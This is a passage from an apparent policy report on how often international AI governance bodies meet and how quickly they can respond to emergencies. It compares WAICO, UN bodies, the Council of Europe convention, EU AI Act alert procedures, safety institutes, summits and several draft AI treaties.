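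A simple model shows how the cost of meetings limits how many are worth holding. Suppose that a body has no special sessions and holds n evenly spaced meetings a year, each at a cost c. Emergencies occur λ times a year, and each day of waiting costs k. The average wait is 365/(2n) days, so the yearly cost is:

C = c × n + λ × k × 365 / (2n)

The first term rises with the number of meetings and the second falls. The total is lowest when:

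n = √(365 × λ × k / (2c))

If there is one emergency a year and a meeting costs as much as ten days of delay, the best number of meetings is about 4.3 a year. This number grows with the square root of the cost of delay, so a day's delay would have to cost four times as much to justify twice as many meetings.

The model assumes that the next meeting always ends the delay. If each meeting had only a one-in-four chance of reaching a decision, the delay would run on to later meetings and last seven times as long on average, and the best number of meetings would rise to about eleven. If instead governments were so deadlocked that no meeting could settle three-quarters of emergencies, extra meetings would help only with the rest. The effective value of λ would fall to a quarter of its original value, and the best number of meetings would halve to about two.

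Meeting at short notice can also leave members poorly prepared. The IAEA's governors had two days to prepare for their meeting on 2 March 2026 about a war in which their own secretariat could not reach Iran's nuclear regulator. When the regular session opened later that day, Grossi repeated much of what he had told them in the morning. *Time frames* uses the rapid response mechanisms of two major organisations to argue that the expertise organisations produce to meet a demand for "timely" knowledge differs in substance from other kinds. Experts who have only a few days must often rely on whatever information is at hand.

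Repeated confrontation in meetings may damage cooperation outside them. In September 2025 the IAEA and Iran agreed in Cairo on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. Iran formally ended the agreement after the Board's November resolution, which it said had disrupted its cooperation with the agency. The resolution probably did less damage than this suggests, because Iran had already declared the agreement void, and the IAEA had reported a week before the vote that Iran had taken no steps to carry it out.

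The same resolution was also useful because it required Grossi to report on Iran's compliance, and he had a report ready for the March 2026 session. Regular meetings can give a secretariat deadlines and governments a shared record of what inspectors have been unable to see, and three or four sessions a year are enough for that.

### Whether regular contact builds trust

Supporters of frequent meetings can reply that urgent decisions depend on trust, which diplomats need time to build. *Keep Friends Close, but Colleagues Closer* (Hardt, 2013) argues that informal relations help to explain why some organisations set up peace operations sooner than others, and that national interests alone do not determine the outcome. Ambassadors who trust one another share more information. They may also tell colleagues early which parts of a text their governments could accept.

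Hardt gives the example of the OSCE's mission in Kosovo. Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008, and Serbia threatened to end the mission, which it could have done alone because the OSCE decides by consensus. The Serbian ambassador had made friends at a regular lunch for the women serving as ambassadors to the OSCE. She argued against her own government's position, and Serbia let the mission continue. This is only one case, and Serbia may have had other reasons to change its mind, but it shows how an ambassador can influence a government as well as carry out its instructions.

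Resident delegations can meet over lunch all year without a formal session, an agenda or interpreters, but a full calendar of official meetings may leave them less time to do so. Frequent contact also doesn't always lead to agreement when governments' interests are far apart. The IAEA's governors live in the same city and see one another often, yet Russia, China and Niger opposed the Board's resolutions on Iran in November 2025, June 2026 and September 2026.

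## How often existing AI bodies meet

The main international bodies that deal with AI meet about once a year, far less often than the IAEA's Board. Most are very new. The UN's forum on AI governance held its first session in July 2026. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed, has a signed agreement but has not yet started work.

Outside the European Union, none of these bodies has the power to inspect an AI developer or order it to withdraw a model. Only the EU has a known procedure for urgent cases that does not depend on a meeting of governments.

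| Body | Who takes part | Meetings | What it can decide | Urgent procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Board | 27 EU states | Several a year | Advice to the European Commission and governments | Experts can alert the Commission, which can act without the Board |
| Network of government AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU | No fixed calendar | Joint tests and methods | None known |
| AI summits | Varies with the host | November 2023, May 2024, February 2025, February 2026 | Non-binding declarations | None known |
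| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN members, companies and civil society | July 2026, May 2027 | Nothing binding | None known |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | One report a year, with briefs in between | Scientific findings | None known |
| WAICO | 38 founding members | One plenary a year, once the agreement is in force | Decisions by consensus or two-thirds | None known |
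| Council of Europe AI convention | States that ratify it | None until it is in force | Recommendations | A majority of parties can require a meeting |

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment*, 2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, lists 37 members. WAICO had 38 members by November.

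WAICO's founding members have signed its agreement, but the organisation does not yet legally exist. The agreement comes into force after three ratifications, and China's legislature was the first to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), published on 10 November. Almost four months after the signing, the agreement still needed two more ratifications. The 1986 nuclear accident convention also needed three and received them within about a month.

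The agreement creates only two organs, a Council and a Secretariat, according to Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. Despite its name, the Council is a plenary organ, unlike the councils of the IAEA and the OPCW, and it needs a quorum of two-thirds of all member states to make decisions. The agreement does not provide for a smaller group of states that can act during the rest of the year.

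With one plenary a year, an emergency would come an average of six months before the next plenary. Members could shorten that wait by holding special sessions, but Magliveras mentions only the annual plenary in his account of the agreement. He also gives no details of the chairperson's powers, which he expects the Council to settle in its rules of procedure. Nothing he describes would prevent the members from using the same rules to create special sessions.

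Those rules could make WAICO either fast or slow to convene. If any member could call a session on 72 hours' notice, the Council could meet as quickly as the IAEA's Board. If a request needed the support of one-third of the members, as it does for a special session of the OPCW's Conference, a state would need 12 of the other 37 founding members to join it.

The Council may need to meet more often to handle routine business. It must approve new members and any contribution from a company, an individual or another outside source. An applicant or donor that just missed the plenary could wait almost a year. The Council can set up subsidiary bodies, so a committee of diplomats in Shanghai could prepare these decisions. It is less clear whether the plenary could let such a committee make them, because the agreement assigns decisions to plenary sessions.

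It is also unclear what WAICO would do in an emergency. Its functions are to match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, help governments build their own expertise, coordinate technical standards and encourage open-source development. One of its purposes is to address AI risks collectively, but its work covers only civilian AI, and Magliveras describes no inspectors or duty to report accidents. He does think it could produce binding principles without a new treaty, but making rules is a different job from responding to a crisis.

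Some Western specialists expect little from WAICO. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at a July 2026 meeting of the Forum for Cooperation on AI, a series of policy discussions, described WAICO as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. They also said that it had few African participants, but ten of the 29 original signatories and 13 of the 37 members on SESEC's list are African. They said, correctly, that no Western country had joined.

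### How few votes can decide

WAICO's Council first tries to reach consensus. If it cannot do so "after every effort has been exhausted", two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. The smallest winning vote therefore depends on how many members attend. If the organisation has n members, the quorum q and the smallest winning vote v at a meeting that barely reaches the quorum are:

q = ⌈2n/3⌉

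v = ⌈2q/3⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For large memberships, v is about four-ninths of n, or 44%. The table assumes that every member at the meeting votes for or against.

| Members | Quorum | Smallest winning vote | Share of all members | Absences that prevent a quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 67% | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 48% | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 47% | 13 |

Magliveras gives lower figures: one vote for three members and 13 votes for 29. If two members vote, one vote is only half, and if 20 vote, 13 is 65%, just short of two-thirds. His figures could be enough if some members abstained, because "present and voting" usually excludes abstentions. But then 13 would not be the minimum for 29 members, because one state could pass a decision alone if the other 19 at a meeting of 20 abstained.

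His broader concern holds even with the corrected numbers. If only three states had ratified the agreement, any two of them could hold a valid meeting and make decisions for the organisation. China could be one of the two, or the other two could outvote it. These early members could also adopt the rules of procedure, including any threshold for special sessions, before the other 35 founding members had a vote. But they want others to join, which gives them a good reason not to do this, and they could wait for more ratifications before deciding anything important.

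The agreement's wording on consensus may cause more trouble in an emergency. Under the OPCW Conference's 24-hour rule, delegates know when they can vote, but under the agreement nobody can say in advance when every effort to reach consensus has been exhausted. A government trying to delay a decision could keep offering new wording and insist that the Council was still making progress. A time limit in the rules of procedure would solve this.

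### The UN's dialogue and scientific panel

Governments promised a UN forum and a scientific panel on AI in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted on 22 September 2024. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, created both bodies on 26 August 2025. IISD's *UN drives global cooperation on AI governance* reports that the forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, formally launched that September. It held its first working session in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, more than 21 months after governments promised it.

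The Dialogue has the widest membership of any AI forum. All 193 UN member states could take part, along with companies, researchers and civil society groups. Six months of consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The session covered four broad themes in two days, so it had little time for any single danger.

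It also cannot make binding rules, and the UN has no plans for a treaty on AI. At a session, governments can question one another and hear the scientific evidence, but anything they agree on has to go through another body to become legally binding.

The Dialogue's second session is due in New York in May 2027, about ten months after the first. Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel* describes the Dialogue as annual, but participants at the July forum noted that its current mandate covers only one more meeting. Unless the General Assembly extends that mandate, the Dialogue will have no regular session after May 2027.

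The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a three-year mandate. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist, co-chair the panel of 40 experts. It presented its first annual report to the Dialogue in July 2026, and its next report will inform the Dialogue's May 2027 session. Resolution 79/325 also provides for the co-chairs to discuss the panel's work with the General Assembly up to twice a year.

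The first report illustrates the problem with an annual cycle. It found that the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind. If d is the doubling time in months, the growth over m months is:

growth factor = 2^(m/d)

Task length would therefore grow by a factor of 3.3 to 8 in the twelve months between annual reports, and by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 in the first six months. The evidence in each report is older than the report itself, because experts need time to review studies and agree on a text. These growth figures measure what agents can do, not how dangerous they are, but they suggest how quickly a yearly assessment can go out of date.

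The panel can publish between annual reports, and it plans shorter briefs on AI and the environment, child safety, and how well different methods of governance work. None of these subjects requires a brief within days. The panel could also issue a brief on a sudden danger, but it has no known procedure for approving one that quickly.

An urgent brief would also have no automatic consequences, unlike a WHO emergency declaration. The co-chairs chose not to recommend policies in the first report because they thought this would politicise the panel's evidence. According to the report, it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. That is a reason to publish early and state the uncertainty, although false alarms could make governments trust the panel less, as they could with WHO.

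### The call for a special session on AGI

Some experts thought the UN's new bodies would be too slow. On 16 March 2026, more than thirty leaders of research institutes, universities and civil society groups published an open letter about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they feared could rewrite its own code and pursue goals beyond human control. One signatory, Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, a research group that studies the future, said the scientific panel would take a year to produce its first findings. But the panel published its first report less than four months after the letter.

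The headline of the Club of Rome's announcement, *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026), says "emergency", but the signatories of the letter asked for a "special session". The General Assembly holds emergency special sessions on threats to peace when the Security Council is deadlocked. In March 2026 the signatories were warning about a future technology, and the Security Council had not tried and failed to act on it. An ordinary special session suited their request better because it can deal with any subject within the UN's remit.

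The signatories addressed the letter to the president of the General Assembly, the Secretary-General and the co-chairs of the scientific panel, none of whom can call such a session alone. The recipients could have encouraged governments to act, but unless the Assembly or the Security Council took up the idea, one state had to formally request the session and 96 others had to agree.

No special session on AGI is known to have followed by early December 2026, though nearly nine months was enough time to hold one under the rules. If one state had requested a session in March and a majority had agreed within the 30 days allowed, it would have opened by early May, two months before the Global Dialogue.

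Even with wide support, governments often take much longer than the rules require. The General Assembly's special session on COVID-19 opened on 3 December 2020, almost nine months after WHO described the disease as a pandemic, and lasted two days. The Assembly had already adopted its main resolutions on COVID-19 by other means, so a special session on AGI might likewise do more to draw attention to the subject than to produce new rules.

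### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, drew up the first binding international treaty on AI, the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the first to sign. Parties agree to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

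The treaty provides for a Conference of the Parties but sets no fixed interval between its meetings. Under Article 23, the Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes the Conference whenever necessary, and must do so if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the member states, requests it. The treaty sets no deadline for opening a requested meeting, but the parties could set one in their rules of procedure, which they must adopt by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force.

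The Conference can discuss how to apply the treaty, make recommendations, consider amendments and help settle disputes. It has no inspectors and can't suspend the use of an AI system. Each party has to report on what it has done, first within two years of joining and then periodically, which is too slow to give warning of an emergency.

None of these meetings can take place yet. Magliveras reports that no state had ratified the convention by the summer of 2026, almost two years after it opened for signature. The European Commission proposed in June 2025 that the EU join (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). The treaty can enter into force only after five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, and a further wait of at least three months. If all five had arrived on 5 December 2026, the treaty would have come into force on 1 April 2027.

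States signed WAICO's agreement 22 months after the European convention, but it may enter into force first because it needs two fewer ratifications and requires less of its members. A government may have to change its laws before joining the European convention, while joining WAICO mainly involves paying a contribution and sending a delegation.

### Alerts in the European Union

The EU has gone furthest in separating urgent action from meetings. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, created an AI Board with one representative from each of the 27 member states. The Board held its first official meeting on 10 September 2024 and has met several times a year since. A national representative chairs it and can ask the Commission's AI Office to convene it. The Board advises the Commission and national authorities and helps them apply the law consistently, but it cannot ban a product.

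The Commission holds the power to act on the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind the main chatbots. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or if it thinks that a model meets the conditions for the act's stricter rules on models with systemic risk.

After an alert, the process can run as follows.

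1. The panel sets out the facts and its reasons, and names a contact at the company.
2. The Commission informs the AI Board, but doesn't need its consent.
3. The Commission can demand documents from the company or carry out its own evaluation of the model.
4. It can hold talks with the company about reducing the risk.
5. If necessary, it can request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that fails to comply can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

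This resembles WHO's procedure for declaring an emergency, except that the experts can start the process themselves and the Commission's measures can be binding. Since governments don't have to meet first, the response time depends on how quickly the experts detect a problem, the Commission decides and the company complies.

The act sets no deadline for the Commission's decision after an alert, and the Commission may decide to do nothing. Detecting a problem could take even longer, because outside experts see little of what happens inside AI companies, although they can ask the Commission to demand information on their behalf. Companies must report without undue delay any serious incident involving a model with systemic risk. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have promised a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the kind of harm.

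The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, so there is little record of how quickly the system works. By then the EU had postponed other parts of the act, which cover high-risk uses of AI, by 16 months. The procedure covers models that companies place on the EU market, so it might not apply to a company in California or Beijing that used a dangerous model only inside its own offices.

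### Government institutes and AI summits

Specialised government institutes may learn of a danger before diplomats do. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, and others followed. A network of these institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

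The network's members compare methods and test models together, but the network has no treaty or council and makes no binding decisions. In an emergency, it would be useful mainly because its specialists already know one another and can talk without a formal meeting. They would also have some early information, because the American institute has agreements with five companies to evaluate their models before release. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, and those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI date from May 2026.

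However, unlike the parties to the nuclear accident convention, no member is known to have a duty to warn the others. An AI institute that found a dangerous capability in an unreleased model might be unable to warn them because it had promised the developer confidentiality or because its government treated the finding as a security secret. At the July forum, participants generally agreed that the world needed independent evaluators beyond these institutes.

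Political leaders meet at a separate series of AI summits, which have no treaty or permanent secretariat. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. The gaps between opening dates grew from 202 days to 265 and then 371. For a random day between the first and the fourth summit, the average wait for the next was:

(202² + 265² + 371²) / (2 × 838) = 148 days

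That is about five months, but the host government picks the date and the agenda, so nobody can rely on the interval. The summits end in non-binding declarations, which governments can refuse to sign, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris. At the Seoul summit, sixteen AI companies also made safety commitments, and ten governments and the EU agreed to work towards the network of institutes.

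Other AI meetings tend to fall close together. In the summer of 2026, five major ones opened within 32 days.

| Meeting | Dates in 2026 | Place |
|---|---|---|
| G7 summit, with AI executives at a working lunch | 15–17 June | Évian |
| Pax Silica summit on AI and chip supply chains, led by the United States | 25–26 June | Washington |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 6–7 July | Geneva |
| AI for Good Global Summit, organised by the UN's telecommunications agency | 7–10 July | Geneva |
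| World AI Conference and a high-level meeting on AI governance | 17–20 July | Shanghai |

If these were five sessions of a single body and the calendar repeated every year, the gaps between sessions would be 10, 11, 1, 10 and 333 days. The average wait for the next session would be 152 days, only about a month less than with a single annual meeting. Holding the meetings close together may still suit officials who would otherwise have to make several trips.

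The five meetings also had different participants. According to the UN panel's report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. Pax Silica includes the United States and its partners but not China, while WAICO includes China but not the United States. Both countries belong to the UN, but the United States sent only a working-level official to speak at the Global Dialogue.

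Companies also attend some of these meetings. The AI for Good Global Commission, which first met on 8 July 2026, has about 44 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. In an emergency, these executives could restrict a model or cut off computing power faster than diplomats could. But the commission's priority is to connect the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, and it has no known role in responding to accidents.

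Participants at the July forum doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much on AI that autumn unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems. One of their examples was how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A government can ask a company to shut down a service, but no one can recall every copy of a downloaded model, so other countries would need a warning quickly.

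## What draft AI treaties say about meetings and emergency powers

Governments have not created an AI body that, like the IAEA, has both international inspectors and a council that can meet within days. Some researchers have drafted treaties to fill this gap. Andrea Miotti published one in 2023, and two longer drafts followed in September and November 2025.

All three would limit how much computation a developer can use to train an AI model. The main limit is 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a chip performs. The three differ in who could act in an emergency.

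| | Miotti, 2023 | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting of all parties | At least once a year | At least once a year, with special sessions "as required" | Review conference every three years |
| Council | None | 15 states | United States and China at first |
| How the council decides | – | Usually by simple majority | By consensus |
| Who can call the council | – | Not specified | Not specified |
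| Emergency change to the limits | None | Director-General, for 30 days | Director-General, for 30 days |
| What can extend it | – | A majority of the council | Both governments |
| Training runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | National regulation | Approved if the agency does not reply within 30 days | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |

### Yearly reviews and national plans

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the treaty and the computing limit. The draft has no clause on special sessions. It has no voting rule for the conference either, so it is unclear whether one state could stop a change to the limit.

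A yearly review may be too slow for a limit of this kind, because better training methods keep reducing the computation needed to build a model of a given ability. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains the November draft, cite an estimate that the amount needed has fallen by a factor of three each year. If a limit stays fixed for t days at that rate, the best legal models improve as much as if the limit had risen by:

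growth factor = 3^(t/365)

After a year, a developer could legally build a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train when the treaty began. To keep legal models from becoming more capable, the conference would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year.

Over 30 days the factor is only 1.09, so sudden advances are a stronger reason for an emergency procedure than steady progress is. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own. If a similar discovery came a month after the yearly conference, the limit could be about seven times too loose for the next eleven months.

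Miotti's draft deals with emergencies mainly through national plans. Each government must show that it can quickly detect and halt dangerous AI development, for example by stopping a training run just before or after it crosses the limit. It must also be able to stop a dangerous model from spreading, such as by cutting off access to it. Governments must test these plans at regular intervals, which the draft doesn't specify. A hotline would connect national leaders, and a similar channel would let AI developers report dangers.

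These measures could shorten detection (D) and implementation (I) without a meeting. Neither 2025 draft requires governments to test emergency plans. This is a serious omission, because an order to stop a training run achieves little if officials don't know which data centre to call. A national plan also offers no protection if the government itself is responsible for the dangerous project. Other states would then have to rely on the UN Security Council, to which the draft requires parties to report suspected violations. The government in question might have a veto there.

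The draft leaves the creation of an international agency to later negotiations. The treaty would take effect 60 days after the second ratification, so it could operate for years without an agency. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), published in Time in September, repeats Miotti's call for a ban and argues against waiting for another warning shot.

### Calling the September draft's council

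The September draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like current techniques. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Its drafters present the text as an illustration and acknowledge that they are not well versed in international law.

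The draft treaty takes its agency's three organs from the OPCW: a conference of all parties, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat. The conference can hold special sessions "as required", but unlike the OPCW's rules, the draft doesn't specify who can require one, how much notice members must get or when the session must open.

Five of the Executive Council's 15 seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the conference elects states to the other ten for two-year terms. The drafters modelled the Council's decision-making on the IAEA Board's, including its two-thirds quorum, but left out the rule that lets any Board member call a meeting on 72 hours' notice. The article on institutions doesn't specify how often the Council must meet or who may call a meeting. It provides for a chair and a vice-chair, but their only task is to preside.

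The new Council could fill this gap at its first meeting by adopting a rule like the IAEA's 72-hour rule, which is in the Board's own rules of procedure. But a government that feared being the subject of urgent meetings could resist such a rule, and the treaty would give the rule's supporters no provision to rely on instead.

### Thirty days to confirm a change

The missing rule matters because the Council has to confirm the Director-General's emergency decisions. Under the September draft, the Director-General can immediately change three things if inaction would pose a security risk:

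- the limits on training computation
- the size of the chip clusters that the agency monitors, initially anything more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025
- the boundaries of the AI research that the treaty restricts

A change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. If the Council could meet only on fixed dates, many changes would lapse before it had a chance to vote. With the IAEA Board's 2026 calendar, the probability that the next regular meeting opens within 30 days of a random day is:

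(30 + 30 + 14 + 30 + 30) / 365 = 37%

Each number counts the days in a gap between meetings that fall within 30 days of the next opening. One is only 14 because the Board's two September meetings are two weeks apart. The OPCW council holds three sessions a year, so the probability that the next one opens within 30 days is 90/365, or 25%. If any member could call a meeting on 72 hours' notice, the Council could vote within about four days, even after spending a full day seeking consensus.

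The Council must try to reach consensus on matters of substance. If it has not done so after 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. The drafters adapted this rule from the one for the OPCW's plenary organ, the Conference, which has the same 24-hour delay but then needs a two-thirds majority.

The draft also leaves the scope and starting point of its 24-hour rule unclear. In Article III, which *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also publishes separately, the rule appears in the paragraph on the Technical Secretariat and refers to accepting "the changes", so it may apply only to technical changes and not to inspections. The draft doesn't specify whether the 24 hours start when the Council receives a proposal, when it meets or when the first attempt at consensus fails. A government that wanted an emergency change to lapse could argue for the latest of these.

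The quorum is ten of the Council's 15 members. If only ten attend and all vote, six votes, or 40% of the Council, can confirm a change. The drafters' notes instead describe the requirement as a simple majority of Council members, which would be eight.

Opponents of an emergency change might do better to miss the meeting than to attend and vote no. If all 15 members vote, it takes eight to defeat a change, but six absences would prevent a quorum and let it lapse. The five permanent members of the Security Council would need only one ally to do this. A rule that kept an emergency change in force until the Council had a quorum would remove the incentive to stay away, though the change might then last far longer than 30 days.

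### A council of two governments

The November version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. It replaces the 15-member Council with one that initially consists of the United States and China. The Council needs consensus for every positive decision, and each Council member can veto decisions of the technical body that replaces the secretariat. Other states can join the agreement, but it has no assembly of all members where they could vote. The Council may invite some of them to take part in its discussions.

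Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement among fewer governments is more responsive. Two governments can confer by telephone, so the lack of rules on notice and quorum matters less than it would for a council of 15. Scher and colleagues also recommend hotlines between the two governments as preparation for a treaty, though the agreement itself doesn't require them.

The Director-General keeps the same 30-day power, but the United States and China must now both agree to extend a change. Either country could therefore end any emergency measure by withholding its approval, whereas a permanent member of the Security Council can be outvoted in the September draft.

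Either government might not have to wait 30 days. One clause keeps an emergency change in effect for that long, but another gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions. According to the drafters' notes, this veto also applies to rapid decisions, which suggests that one government could cancel a change on the first day. If the Director-General tightened a limit because of a discovery in an American laboratory, the US government could restore the old limit the same day. The agreement needs to specify which clause prevails.

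The Director-General's appointment also depends on consensus. If the two governments couldn't agree on a successor, the post could fall vacant, and the agreement doesn't provide for an acting head who could use the emergency power. The September draft allows two-thirds of the Council to make the appointment, so one hostile government can't keep the post empty.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, keeps both the two-member Council and the 30-day power. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) acknowledged in their July version of the agreement that the political will to put it in place did not yet exist.

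### Inspections and disputes

Both 2025 drafts borrow the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, along with much of its procedure for disputes. The table compares their deadlines.

| Step | Chemical Weapons Convention | Both 2025 AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge another state's concern | No deadline | 36 hours |
| Explain the matter | 10 days | 5 days |
| Council decides on a challenge inspection | 12 hours | No deadline |
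| Inspectors gain access to the site | Up to 5 days after the state is warned | 24 hours after the call for an inspection |
| Notice of withdrawal from the treaty | 90 days | 12 months |

The drafters gave the accused state less time but dropped the deadline for the Council. A chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The AI drafts instead require the Council to approve each inspection, by a majority in the September draft and by consensus in the November draft, so delay helps the accused state.

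Suppose that the September draft's Council adopted the IAEA Board's notice period and that the 24-hour consensus rule covered inspections. The time from a request to access would be:

72 + 24 + 24 = 120 hours

That is five days, about as long as the chemical weapons procedure can take. The accused state would probably learn of the request when the meeting was called. An operator can stop a training run and delete its records much faster than that, though thousands of chips are harder to hide. Both drafts let officials watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, but only during the last 24 hours.

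Unlike the chemical weapons rules, neither draft bars the accused state from voting. Under the September draft, its vote would be one of 15. Under the November version, the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having each country run its own verification programme and receive all the technical body's information. Inspectors would also work continuously at declared data centres. But these arrangements help least with secret sites, which are the main reason to have challenge inspections.

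Two further conditions could slow or prevent an inspection. The inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must both approve the team, although the agency is supposed to keep lists of acceptable inspectors ready. No party has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the Council changes the number.

The drafters set a five-day deadline for explanations, half that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, because digital technology moves quickly, and they think even five days may be too long. They hope the whole process is fast enough for governments to wait for a ruling before using force. But the Council has no deadline to rule after the five days. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that still has doubts can ask for a special session of the Conference. The September draft has no comparable step, and the November version has no conference that could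 take up the matter between its reviews, which happen every three years.

### When silence means consent

The September draft also lets ordinary training runs go ahead by default. A party must report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before it starts, and the run can begin if the agency has not replied within 30 days. The agency can extend this period as often as it likes, though parties can appeal excessive delays.

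Both of the draft's 30-day rules loosen control if the institutions do nothing. A training run is approved if the agency misses its deadline, and an emergency limit lapses if the Council fails to meet. This is an odd choice for a treaty meant to prevent extinction, but it may make the treaty easier for governments to accept, because an overworked agency can't hold up their companies indefinitely without asking for more time.

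The November version reverses the first default. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the site and approve the run in writing, with no deadline for either. A company in France or India could wait indefinitely if one inspector did not reply. The second default stays the same, so an emergency limit still lapses if the Council does nothing.

If a government discovers a training run above the limit, both drafts require it to halt and report the run. They give no deadline in hours, unlike the International Health Regulations.

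### Acting without the Council

The fastest procedure in both 2025 drafts lets a single government use force. If a party has credible evidence that anyone is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to, it may take "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. The party should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, but it can skip them in an emergency.

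The action does not need approval at a meeting. The government must publish a statement of the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping it, at the start or as soon as security permits. The Council then reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate, again with no deadline.

This has no close precedent in nuclear or chemical weapons law, under which serious cases are referred to the Security Council. The drafters instead rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would dispute that training an AI model is an attack. It also requires states to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council immediately, a requirement the drafts don't repeat.

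The drafters' examples of earlier protective action include the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA's Board met within days of those strikes but adopted no resolution on them, which is a bad sign for the review clause. The November version would make a critical finding even less likely in the cases that matter most, where the United States or China carried out the strike, because either country could veto a finding against itself.

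The clause's drafters argue that powerful states would act anyway, that written conditions are better than none, and that an open threat deters violations. This is a reasonable case for requiring a public statement. It is less convincing as a case for barring other parties from retaliating, because they would have to accept the attacker's account of the evidence before any council had examined it.

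### Changing the treaty itself

Under the September draft, a majority of the Council can make a technical change, such as a new computing limit, permanent. That could take days, whereas the listing of Novichok nerve agents took legal effect 27 months after the Salisbury attack. Changing the treaty's purposes or voting rules is much harder, because one-third of the parties must support considering the amendment and every party must accept it.

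If the Council recommends an amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar 90-day period for changes to its lists of chemicals, but there an objection sends the proposal to the Conference, which can adopt it by a two-thirds vote. The AI draft has no such vote, so one objection blocks the amendment.

In the November version, the United States and China can amend the agreement for everyone as soon as the two agree, without ratification by the other parties. This removes the wait between adoption and legal effect (E), which lasted almost a decade for ICAO's latest amendment. But a state that objected could leave only after 12 months' notice, during which it would have to give up or disable all its large chip clusters.

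Both drafts also provide for a review conference every three years. The drafters took the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty but shortened its five-year interval because AI changes quickly. They suggest that even three years may be too long.

### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

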